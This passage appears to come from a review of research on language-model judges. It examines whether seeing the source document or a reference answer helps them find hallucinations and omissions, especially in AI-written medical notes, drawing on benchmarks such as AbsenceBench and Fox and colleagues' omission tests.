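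These medical studies probably exaggerate the gain. Both teams selected hallucinations that a model had missed without seeing the source, and in *MedFabric* that model was GPT-4o itself. This selection lowers the scores judges get without the source. Still, Kumar and colleagues found an effect in the same direction across many more models.

### Which errors become easier to find

A judge can spot a misspelt word from the output alone, but may need the source to spot a wrong date. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues rated 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence lies outside the output. Seeing the source helped judges more when more of the evidence was outside, with a rank correlation of 0.646. It lowered the share of errors found by 10 points on average when all the evidence was in the output, and raised it by 21 points when all of it was outside.

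By this logic, seeing the source should help judges most with omissions, but the main tests hardly contain any. RAGTruth's annotators marked passages in the answers, FRANK's annotators labelled sentences, and LLM-AggreFact consists of claims. These labels apply to text that is present, so they can't mark a missing fact. The gains reported so far are therefore gains in finding errors in what was written, and they don't establish that a judge with the source catches omissions.

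Translation is an exception, because professional annotators do mark omissions there. Kumar and colleagues predicted that the source would help most with omissions, then with mistranslations, and least with fluency. Instead, the judge found fewer errors overall when it saw the source, by 7 points for English to German and 11 points for English to Russian. They suspect that the source leads the judge to concentrate on whether the meaning carried over, in a language it handles less well than English. *Lost in the Source Language* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already found that the source sometimes makes language models worse at evaluating translations. Without these two language pairs, the correlation across error categories drops to 0.578, below the threshold of 0.6 that Kumar and colleagues had set.

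A more encouraging result comes from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or keywords. A judge that saw only the response and a list of possible requirement types found 37.5% of the violations, while one that also saw the source, in this case the instruction, found 77.9%. Some of these violations must be omissions, such as a missing keyword, but the result doesn't separate them from other failures. An instruction is also an unusually convenient source because, unlike a consultation transcript, it states outright what the output has to contain.

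Even here, the gain fell from 57 points for instructions with one requirement to 33 or 34 points for those with two or three. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that it would grow with the number of requirements.

They also compared questions that need a complete list of answers, such as "Which of my medicines cause drowsiness?", with questions that need only one, such as "Where can I buy stamps?" A language model sorted the questions behind 166 RAGTruth answers into these two types. Without the source, the judge found 53.4% of the marked errors when the question needed a complete list and 70.5% when one answer was enough. Seeing the source raised these rates by 38.9 and 25.1 points respectively, bringing both above 92%.

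The difference between these gains is 13.8 points, with a p-value of 0.052 and a confidence interval from −2 to +30 points, so it is suggestive at best. Judges without the source may do worst on the questions where omissions matter most, but this experiment doesn't measure whether they miss omissions, because it again counted wrong statements and not items missing from the list.

*MedHallu* comes closer with a category for answers that stay on topic but leave out essential details, such as "Penicillin kills bacteria" in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. This was the hardest of four categories for the small model that Pandit and colleagues used to compare them, which detected 54% of these answers and 76.6% of those with invented evidence.

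### Wrong, diluted and shortened sources

A judge needs the right source document to find more errors without raising more false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues attached a document belonging to another RAGTruth item, the share of errors the judge found rose from 60.7% to 76.1%, but false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge was objecting more often overall, and some of the extra objections happened to match errors. With the right document, it found 92.3% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer.

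In Kwok and colleagues' test, giving a judge the wrong passage was worse than giving it none. GPT-4o's score fell from 60.2 to 47.2 and Qwen3-4B's from 57.4 to 35.0, close to the 33.3 a judge would get by always returning the same verdict. They chose the wrong passages deliberately because ordinary retrieval rarely failed on their benchmark. They also tested a simple safeguard that withholds a verdict if the passage shares too few words with the question. On a mixture of right and wrong passages, this raised the score from 61.0 to 74.2 but left half the cases to human reviewers.

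Irrelevant context isn't always harmful, however. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judged whether user requests were safe. Explaining recent slang or events in the request raised F1 by 0.06 on average, while explanations that belonged to other requests made little difference. A judge can probably ignore the definition of a word that isn't in the request more easily than a document presented as the evidence. The right explanations didn't consistently help on a second set of requests, in four other languages, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

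Adding irrelevant documents to the right source apparently makes a judge only slightly worse at finding errors. Kumar and colleagues' judge found 92.3% of the errors with no irrelevant documents, and 90.3%, 88.7% and 87.3% with 2, 5 and 10 of them.

It can also manage with much less than the whole source. For each claim in an answer, Kumar and colleagues picked the three source sentences nearest to it, which together made up 11% of the source. A judge that saw only these found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% for the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target they had set. (These counts are lower than the earlier ones partly because the prompt now also spelled out the requirements, which mainly reduced false alarms.)

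This saving is attractive for checking what an answer claims, but it looks dangerous for catching omissions, because the method selects source sentences that resemble something already in the output. For the scribe's note about a cough, it would select the sentences about the cough, the chest examination and when to return. The patient's remark that he feels hot all the time resembles nothing in the note, so the method would probably drop it, and the judge would be no more able to catch the omission than if it had never seen the transcript.

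Requiring evidence for each complaint reduced the share of errors found by less than shortening the source did. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and made the judge cite one for every defect, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88, and the share of errors found dropped by only half a point. Unlike with the shortened source, the judge still sees the full text, so it could support a complaint about a missing fact by citing the sentence that contains it, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test that use.

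### Having the source without using it

Showing the judge the supporting knowledge raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852 on HaluEval's question-answering task. Accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Both of these gains are within the margin of error. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge can't make use of such a long source.

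Results from a different kind of detector support that explanation. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small model trained to spot HaluEval's hallucinations. Its F1 on summaries was 0.96 with the source document and 0.73 without it, whereas on question answering the source made a difference of only about 1%. The documents evidently contain usable evidence about the summaries, even though Gemini gained almost nothing from them. Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers removed the source only at test time, after training the model with it.

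Kumar and colleagues tried two ways to help judges with long documents. Showing the judge only the most relevant parts barely changed balanced accuracy, which went from 0.692 to 0.680. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered it from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

Checkers also struggle when the source is a scientific paper. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted false statements in peer reviews and gave four specialised checkers passages retrieved from the paper under review. On whole reviews, the checkers' verdicts had almost no correlation with the truth (at most 0.03). But a general language model given retrieved passages and some worked examples reached 0.61 on single sentences.

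Judges can make little use of a source even when it's a single image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Adding the image raised accuracy by less than 3 points on one benchmark, where two of the six models did slightly worse with it, and by less than 5 points on another. The judges tended to pick the more detailed answer. The same models often answered correctly when asked the question directly, so they could read the image but rarely used it to judge. Having the judge first correct both answers against the image, and then compare them with the corrected version, improved performance by up to 9.8%.

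Even a judge that uses its source may have no suitable category for what it finds. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink, whose judge reads the full conversation. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of them. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or the order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the only other categories on its form were "intent" and "personalization". The pass-or-fail check did not use the form and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule.

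## Can a reference answer replace the source?

Giving the judge a reference answer instead of the source works well for questions with a single right answer. Reference answers are short, and many benchmarks already have one for every question, while long sources take a lot of compute to process and judges sometimes make little use of them. For a summary or a medical note, though, the reference is just one of several acceptable outputs, and it can have omissions of its own.

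Let $N$ be the set of facts an output needs, $F$ the facts in the reference and $Y$ the facts in the output. The omissions are the needed facts missing from the output, $N \setminus Y$. A judge that compares the output with the reference can only list the reference's facts missing from the output, $F \setminus Y$. The two lists agree for every possible output only if $F = N$, meaning the reference contains everything the output needs and nothing optional.

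Suppose a note on the cough consultation needs ten facts. The doctor's note has eight of them plus four optional details, but leaves out that the patient feels hot and that penicillin gives him a rash. The AI note includes the rash but leaves out three needed facts, including that he feels hot, and three of the optional details. A judge comparing the two notes will list five missing items. Only two of these are needed facts, and the judge will miss the third because the doctor's note also leaves out that the patient feels hot. The judge may also call the rash an invention, since the doctor never wrote it down.

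### Questions with one right answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference helps a judge when an answer is either right or wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts graded the 1,200 answers, failing any that were wrong in any part. Five of the models then acted as judges, seeing the question with either no reference, their own answer as a reference, or a reference written by a person.

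The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance), split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself.

| Reference | Grading one answer: questions it got right | Grading one answer: questions it got wrong | Choosing between two: questions it got right | Choosing between two: questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
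| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a human-written reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer, and using its own wrong answer as a reference didn't help. A human-written reference removed most of this weakness and also helped the other four judges. With one, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without one. Some of the judges' agreement with the experts may be due to the experts having the same references in front of them when they graded.

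The reference has to be correct, though. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall agreement with the experts was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none. It fell to 0.21 when people had edited the references to reach a wrong answer. A reference belonging to a different question didn't lower agreement below the level with no reference (0.50), presumably because the judges could tell that it was irrelevant. GPT-4o's own answers worked nearly as well as human-written references (0.61) once people had verified them. Verification matters because Krumdick and colleagues found faults in 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench.

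*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple explanation of why judges do badly on questions they can't answer. A judge with no reference has to solve the question itself and compare its solution with the answer under review. Suppose it solves a share $c$ of questions with $k$ possible answers, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong ones. It then accepts a correct answer with probability $c$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$, so its balanced accuracy is

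$$\frac{1}{2}\left(c + 1 - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

With four options, a judge that solves 70% of the questions scores 0.80, and one that guesses ($c = 0.25$) scores 0.5. A correct reference gives the judge the answer, which is like setting $c$ to 1.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. The model above predicts the opposite for free-text answers, because $k$ is so large that the judge should almost never accept a wrong answer and most of its errors should be rejections of correct ones. In the same study, adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and on a sample that people also graded, the changes mostly agreed with the human verdicts. Ratings were similarly generous in *Reference-Free Rating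 of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), where the scores from 12 judges without a reference clustered near the top of the scale.

Real judges probably read the proposed answer first, without solving the question independently, and may accept it because it looks reasonable. They may therefore miss omissions, since an incomplete answer can also look reasonable.

A good answer key makes grading much easier. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap judges with a marking rubric gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive judges, and that nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other.

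An answer key doesn't make a weak judge reliable. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two small open models graded 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Neither could tell right answers from wrong ones without the key. With it, the smaller model still accepted 17% of the wrong answers and rejected 7% of the right ones. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so these errors raised the reported accuracy to 32.5%.

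### One acceptable summary among many

Kumar and colleagues gave the same judge a reference on two kinds of task. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article for FRANK's news summaries, and the correct answer for HaluEval's question answering. The balanced accuracies were as follows.

| What the judge had besides the output | FRANK summaries | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
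| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On the summaries, the judge did no better with the reference alone than with neither the reference nor the article. Adding the reference to the article removed about three quarters of the improvement that the article alone had produced. The judge caught more of the wrong sentences (93%, up from 84% with the article alone), but it also flagged 70% of the correct ones, up from 31%. On the questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the source.

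The difference comes from the number of acceptable outputs. When a question has one correct answer, a correct response has to agree with the reference, but an article can have many acceptable summaries. Suppose a news article contains 20 facts and a summary has room for five. If two writers each pick five at random, any fact in one summary has a 25% chance of appearing in the other. A judge that marks a sentence as wrong whenever the reference doesn't support it would reject 75% of the correct sentences on average. Real writers agree more often because they mostly recognise the main news, but they still choose some different facts.

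In the same example, a perfectly good summary would lack 3.75 of the reference's five facts on average, and a judge that used the reference to look for omissions could report every one of them as missing. Kumar and colleagues couldn't measure this with FRANK because its labels don't cover omissions.

Their comparison is also limited to one judge and one collection for each kind of task, although repeat runs gave almost the same figures. The HaluEval run was exploratory, and part of the reference's advantage there arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy to pass. The share of hallucinated answers the judge caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

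*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found the same split with other judges. A reference raised the accuracy of a small judge, Kev-4B, to 88% on JudgeBench, where most questions have a checkable answer. On a test of precise instruction-following, where many different responses can be correct, it scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

Even short factual questions often have more than one acceptable answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that requiring an exact match with a listed answer rejected 42% of correct answers, because of paraphrases, incomplete lists and partly wrong references. An LLM judge with the same lists was more flexible, but most of its errors were also rejections of correct answers. Across 624 answers, it wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5.

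They also picked out 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but the dataset's reference-based labels marked as wrong. Judges that saw only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges that saw retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. For this kind of question, agreement with a reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement is much weaker evidence that it's wrong.

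### Why the reference wins when a judge has both

When given both the article and a reference summary, Kumar and colleagues' judge behaved more like a judge with only the reference than one that used the article for facts and the reference as a guide. They suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for support that may not be there, though they didn't test this explanation.

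Translation researchers have found a similar preference. Gain and colleagues took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the original sentence or the human reference with one from an unrelated example. The translation becomes wrong only when the original is replaced, so a metric that measures meaning should react more strongly to that change.

All three metrics tested reacted more strongly to the reference than to the source overall. COMET, a widely used metric, dropped from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source and to 0.45 with the wrong reference, a loss more than ten times as large. The reference-to-source ratio was 1.50 for XCOMET-XXL and averaged 1.34 for MetricX. MetricX reacted more strongly to the reference for translations into English (1.68) but about equally to both for translations out of English (0.99).

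These metrics are models trained specifically to score translations, so the result may not carry over to general-purpose judges. For those, Gain and colleagues rely on earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked translation systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when it saw the reference and the translation, and 0.876 when it also saw the original. Gain and colleagues conclude that language models are better at comparing texts in the same language than across languages.

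That makes the reference useful for predicting human scores on average, but it doesn't help when the human translator and the machine both dropped the same clause. Gain and colleagues propose that a judge could assess the translation against the original before seeing any reference, but they caution that such methods still need testing.

### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

A reference can also fail because the judge ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on general-knowledge and science questions after replacing the correct reference with a wrong name or term. For a question about goalkeepers, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with someone who wasn't a footballer. Each judge was supposed to accept answers that matched the reference it was given and reject the others, even when the reference contradicted its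 own knowledge.

Many judges couldn't do this. When the replacement was random, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by rejecting every answer. Its most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the new reference. The drop almost vanished when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, so the judges evidently understood the task. Firmer instructions helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step helped when the replacement was plausible but often made things worse when it was random.

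Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation, which seems too strong given their results. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and on one set of questions where Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points, its reasoning version lost 7.2. The altered references were also false, so a judge that rejected them was factually correct, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges grade correctly by overruling a wrong reference. Following the reference matters most when it is newer than the judge's knowledge. Fortunately, judges followed the reference most closely on questions about fast-changing facts, where their prior knowledge is probably weaker.

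*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found much less resistance to wrong references. Its four judges checked the values that AI agents entered when calling software tools, using a reference text that contained the right value. When the researchers changed only that value to a wrong one, the judges' acceptance rate across two benchmarks fell by 15 to 57 points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong values.

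The two results are consistent if judges override a reference only when it contradicts strong prior knowledge. A model's training may cover who kept goal for Italy, but not what a particular patient told a doctor. A judge of medical notes will therefore probably accept the doctor's note as correct, even where it leaves something out.

### How complete are human-written references?

Doctors' notes leave out a lot. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts of the same consultations. The notes came from two public collections that researchers use as answer keys, 53 from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench. Every note had material discrepancies with its transcript, averaging 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

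The PriMock57 notes had 1,030 discrepancies, including minor ones, and 574 of these (56%) were missing facts. The rest included outright errors and guesses recorded as diagnoses. Fox and colleagues graded 345 of the 1,030 as critical.

Fox and colleagues did the auditing themselves, probably with language models, since they mention instructing the auditor not to penalise valid paraphrase and used model critics for a related check when building their benchmark. If they did use models, the counts depend on how reliably a model can compare a note with a transcript, which is the ability in question. The standard was also stricter than good clinical practice. So although the audit is good evidence that the doctors' notes don't include everything the patients said, it does little to show that the notes were bad.

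Scores also depend on which reference the researchers choose. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), one annotator's work scored 91.6 against one reference and 86.7 against another, while a second annotator's score changed by only 2 points.

Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcripts and repaired the clinicians' notes to match. After the repairs, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest remaining check.

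## Does a judge that has the source notice what is missing?

If doctors' own notes leave out so much, a judge looking for omissions is better off with the transcript. Judges with the transcript still miss most omissions, though how many depends on the model and on whether it can reason before answering.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a very simple form of this ability. Models receive a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and must list the missing lines. The documents are poems, number sequences, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The task requires no judgement about what matters, and a short program could solve it by comparing the two versions line by line.

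Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did best of the 14 models, with an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. It scored 87.3 on poems and 95.4 on numbers but only 30.9 on code changes. GPT-4o averaged 42.0. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for medical notes, where a single missing fact can matter.

Fu and colleagues then inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, and asked three models to find them. The models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes, roughly 57 points higher on average than on deletions. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to find, because a sentence from Harry Potter stands out in a poem or code even to a reader who has never seen the original.

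They suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text. Roughly, the model forms a query for the word it is processing, compares it with a key for each word it has read, and draws most on the words whose keys match best. A deleted line has no key in the copy, so the model has nothing to match. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1.

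That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where. The deleted line also has a key in the original, and a model could search the copy for each line of the original, which is the sort of search attention is good at. So the problem may be that models don't run this search unprompted. In any case, markers can't help a judge of medical notes, because placing them requires already knowing where the omissions are.

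These scores are old. The ranking on the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists Gemini 2.5 Flash first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second, both from 2025. Current models would presumably do better.

Fu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score on their test wouldn't show that a model can find omissions in general, because they tested only literal deletions with both versions side by side. A medical note rewrites a conversation, so a judge has to notice a missing fact when most of the wording differs anyway.

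### Medical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues built a test for this harder case. They needed notes that were known to be missing a particular fact, and making them took several steps.

First, a model listed the clinically important facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and supported each fact with a quotation. Further model calls checked whether the transcript established these facts, whether they mattered, and whether any information had come from elsewhere. Fox and colleagues discarded lists that still had serious problems after one revision. To see whether the method missed facts, they ran it on consultations they had written themselves. In the 27 of 30 lists that passed the checks, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had written down.

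They used these lists to repair the clinicians' notes, producing a sound version of each. They then made a flawed version by deleting one fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. Models from different companies checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed this last check. The others failed mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues therefore also included partial removals. Of the 293 omission pairs they used for testing, 150 had no trace of the fact left, 86 kept a fragment of it, and 57 still stated it in full elsewhere in the note. For comparison, they used 202 commission pairs, in which the flawed note had an added or altered statement.

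### Eight judges with the transcript

The eight judges in the main experiment used the same GPT model and saw both the transcript and the note, but they differed in three ways. Some checked only that the transcript supported everything in the note (faithfulness), while others also checked whether anything important was missing (completeness). Some answered yes or no, while others gave a score from 0 to 10. Some gave one verdict, while others gave eight, which Fox and colleagues combined.

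| Checked | Answer | Verdicts | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
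| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges were far better at telling a note from its error-free version when the error was a wrong statement than when it was an omission. The faithfulness judges aren't good evidence for this, because they weren't asked to look for omissions. The four judges that also checked completeness give a fairer comparison. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 on wrong statements and 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

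When it judged each note without its twin, the best scored design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.51. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, this judge would flag about 8 of them, along with nearly 60 sound notes. About 12% of the flagged notes would have an omission, compared with 10% of all notes, so the flags would be almost useless for deciding which notes to check.

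A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. The AUC measures how well scores separate flawed notes from sound ones across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed note scores worse than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance. The four scored designs had AUCs between 0.549 and 0.575.

The best design did better on omissions that mattered more, with a paired discrimination of 0.683 for critical facts and 0.568 for peripheral ones. It also did better when the fact had disappeared completely (0.690) than when the note stated it again elsewhere (0.526). The latter cases arguably aren't omissions, but Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of 61 such pairs the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a reader might not look for it. Even without these cases, the same judge did far worse on omissions (0.690) than on commissions (0.939).

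The gap also doesn't seem to arise because the planted commissions were unusually easy to spot. Fox and colleagues ran the same design on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians. All of these errors are wrong statements, and the judge had no source to check them against. It still found 51.3% of them at a 10% false-alarm rate. The texts differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the judge seems to have been much better at finding wrong statements without a source than at finding missing facts with one.

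### Five attempted fixes

The table already contains three possible remedies. Asking about completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05 on average, but it mainly made the judge flag more notes of every kind. The MEDEC texts have no omissions to find, yet when Fox and colleagues added completeness to the prompt, the judge flagged 96.8% of the texts with errors, up from 87.8%, and 72.9% of the sound ones, up from 52.8%. With the threshold set to allow 10% false alarms, the judge found the same share of errors with either prompt.

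Asking for a score instead of a yes or no also added about 0.05, but the judge then flagged fewer notes of both kinds.

Combining eight verdicts helped least, adding about 0.04 on average. Under the scored completeness design, it raised paired discrimination, which counts ties as half, from 0.585 to 0.634. The share of flawed notes that scored below their twins rose from 27% to 43%, but this overstates the gain because averaging several scores also broke many ties in the wrong direction. The share of ties fell from 63% to 41%, while the share of pairs ordered the wrong way round rose from 10% to 16%.

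The fourth remedy, rewording the prompt, was more promising. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that sells AI evaluation tools, and the prompt for one of its judges included a line saying that omissions are not errors. The judge detected 16.4% of omissions with the original prompt, 13.1% with that line deleted, and 25.6% with the line replaced by an instruction to report omissions. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three versions, so the new instruction did more than shift the judge's threshold. The judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions, and its false-alarm rate was above the 10% that Fox and colleagues consider usable.

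Finally, they used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA runs a judge on example notes, has a language model revise the prompt based on the judge's mistakes, and keeps revisions that score better. When the search started from the best of the eight designs, the winning prompt improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on notes the search hadn't used, far less than the variation between runs. It caught 11 of 131 omissions, while the original prompt caught 17 at the same false-alarm rate.

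An earlier search produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one. That is a sensible strategy, but the judge couldn't carry it out because it had to answer almost immediately. The searches may therefore have failed as much because of this limit as because of the prompts.

### Letting the judge reason

The judges in the main experiment had no reasoning step and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which is several hundred words. Fox and colleagues chose these settings to match what companies typically spend on checking outputs. But a clinic could spend more, and doing so changes the results.

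For the plain scored judge that checked completeness, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.641 with a medium reasoning setting and to 0.670 with a high one. These figures come from 131 of the 293 omission pairs, so the starting point differs slightly from the table. The gain of 0.10 at the high setting (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15) is unlikely to be due to chance, and is about twice what asking about completeness or using a score added on average.

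Reasoning didn't help every prompt, however. A detailed prompt written to find omissions, with eight worked examples, improved only from 0.635 to 0.649. Judges still performed at about chance on facts that the note repeated elsewhere. Reasoning also made judges better at finding commissions, so the gap between omissions and commissions didn't close, although this part of the test had only 20 commission pairs.

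Fox and colleagues didn't work out a flagging rule for the plain judge with reasoning, so we don't know how many omissions it would catch in single notes. A result with another model suggests it could catch many more than 8.3%. When they gave a Gemini model the scored completeness prompt, it caught 19% to 21% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 1% to 4%, which meets their standard for usable detection. In the clinic with 1,000 notes, it would flag about 20 of the 100 flawed notes and between 8 and 32 of the sound ones. The Gemini model can't run with reasoning turned off, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the reasoning or the model.

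Gemini showed the same general pattern, scoring 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions with the two designs tested, but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. Results from two model families therefore support the claim that judges are worse at finding omissions than wrong statements. The stronger claim, that plain judges can't usefully detect omissions at all, holds only for one model under tight limits.

Reasoning also helped with deleted lines, though less. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per document, more than the two versions of the document combined. Fu and colleagues suspect the models were writing out the original again to find the gaps, which wouldn't work as well when the missing content is a fact rather than a line.

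Larger models don't necessarily close the gap either. Chen and colleagues compared how well Qwen2.5 models judged proposed answers with how well they listed all the acceptable ones. From the smallest model to the largest, judging scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and listing scores from 0.26 to 0.48. A judge looking for omissions needs a skill closer to listing, unless it is given a list.

### How common omissions are in real notes

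All of these omissions were planted, one per note. Notes from commercial scribes are messier, and their omissions are hard to count.

In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, which suggests that they are the most common kind of mistake. Fox and colleagues also ran their own audit, testing three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines.

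That figure depends heavily on the standard of proof. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. The panel that reviewed suspected failures confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A wrong dose is easy to check against the transcript, but people can disagree about whether a missing detail belonged in the note. Strict audits therefore probably undercount omissions.

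Ordinary quality ratings don't show whether a judge notices what is missing. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that AI-written notes score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often prefer them. It also warns that these notes can contain omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

Fox and colleagues then tested their best plain judge, still without reasoning, on 261 of the commercial notes. It flagged 29.9% of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 9.8% of the 174 notes that the panel had cleared. The judge did much better here than on the planted omissions, and it just met the study's definition of usable detection.

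One possible reason is that real notes can have more than one fault, which gives a judge more chances to object. Another is that the confirmed omissions may be unusually easy to spot, since the audit had to find them first. But the audit probably missed omissions in some of the cleared notes, so some of the false alarms were probably correct. Planted omissions make for a cleaner experiment, but they seem to understate how well plain judges do on notes with confirmed omissions.

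Composo's business is another reason for some caution, because the company benefits if ordinary judges look inadequate, and Fox and colleagues recommend their own method instead. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts on it, so others can check the main results. But no outside clinician has confirmed that the deleted facts count as real documentation failures, since the physician who checked a sample of the items is a co-author.

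### An independent check on completeness

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reached similar conclusions in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026). They asked judges whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question left out anything the patient needed to know. The judges had no transcript or other source, so they had to rely on their own medical knowledge. The study therefore tests judges' sense of what an answer should contain more than their ability to compare two texts.

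The study tested three models (GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra biomedical training) with several scoring methods. On 540 answers that clinicians had checked for omissions, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. On 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a larger collection with criteria written by clinicians, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The HealthBench results exclude one scoring method that was too similar to the way the answers had been graded. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a clinic would have had to review at least 90% of all answers, so the judge would have saved it almost no work.

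As with the medical notes, better prompts mostly changed how much the judges flagged. On HealthBench, with a simple three-point scale, adding worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information raised Llama's detection rate from 4% to 47%. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains entirely to a shift in the threshold. That seems slightly too strong, because Llama's AUC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.63. But the same change lowered GPT-5 Mini's AUC from 0.64 to 0.58, so it didn't reliably improve judging.

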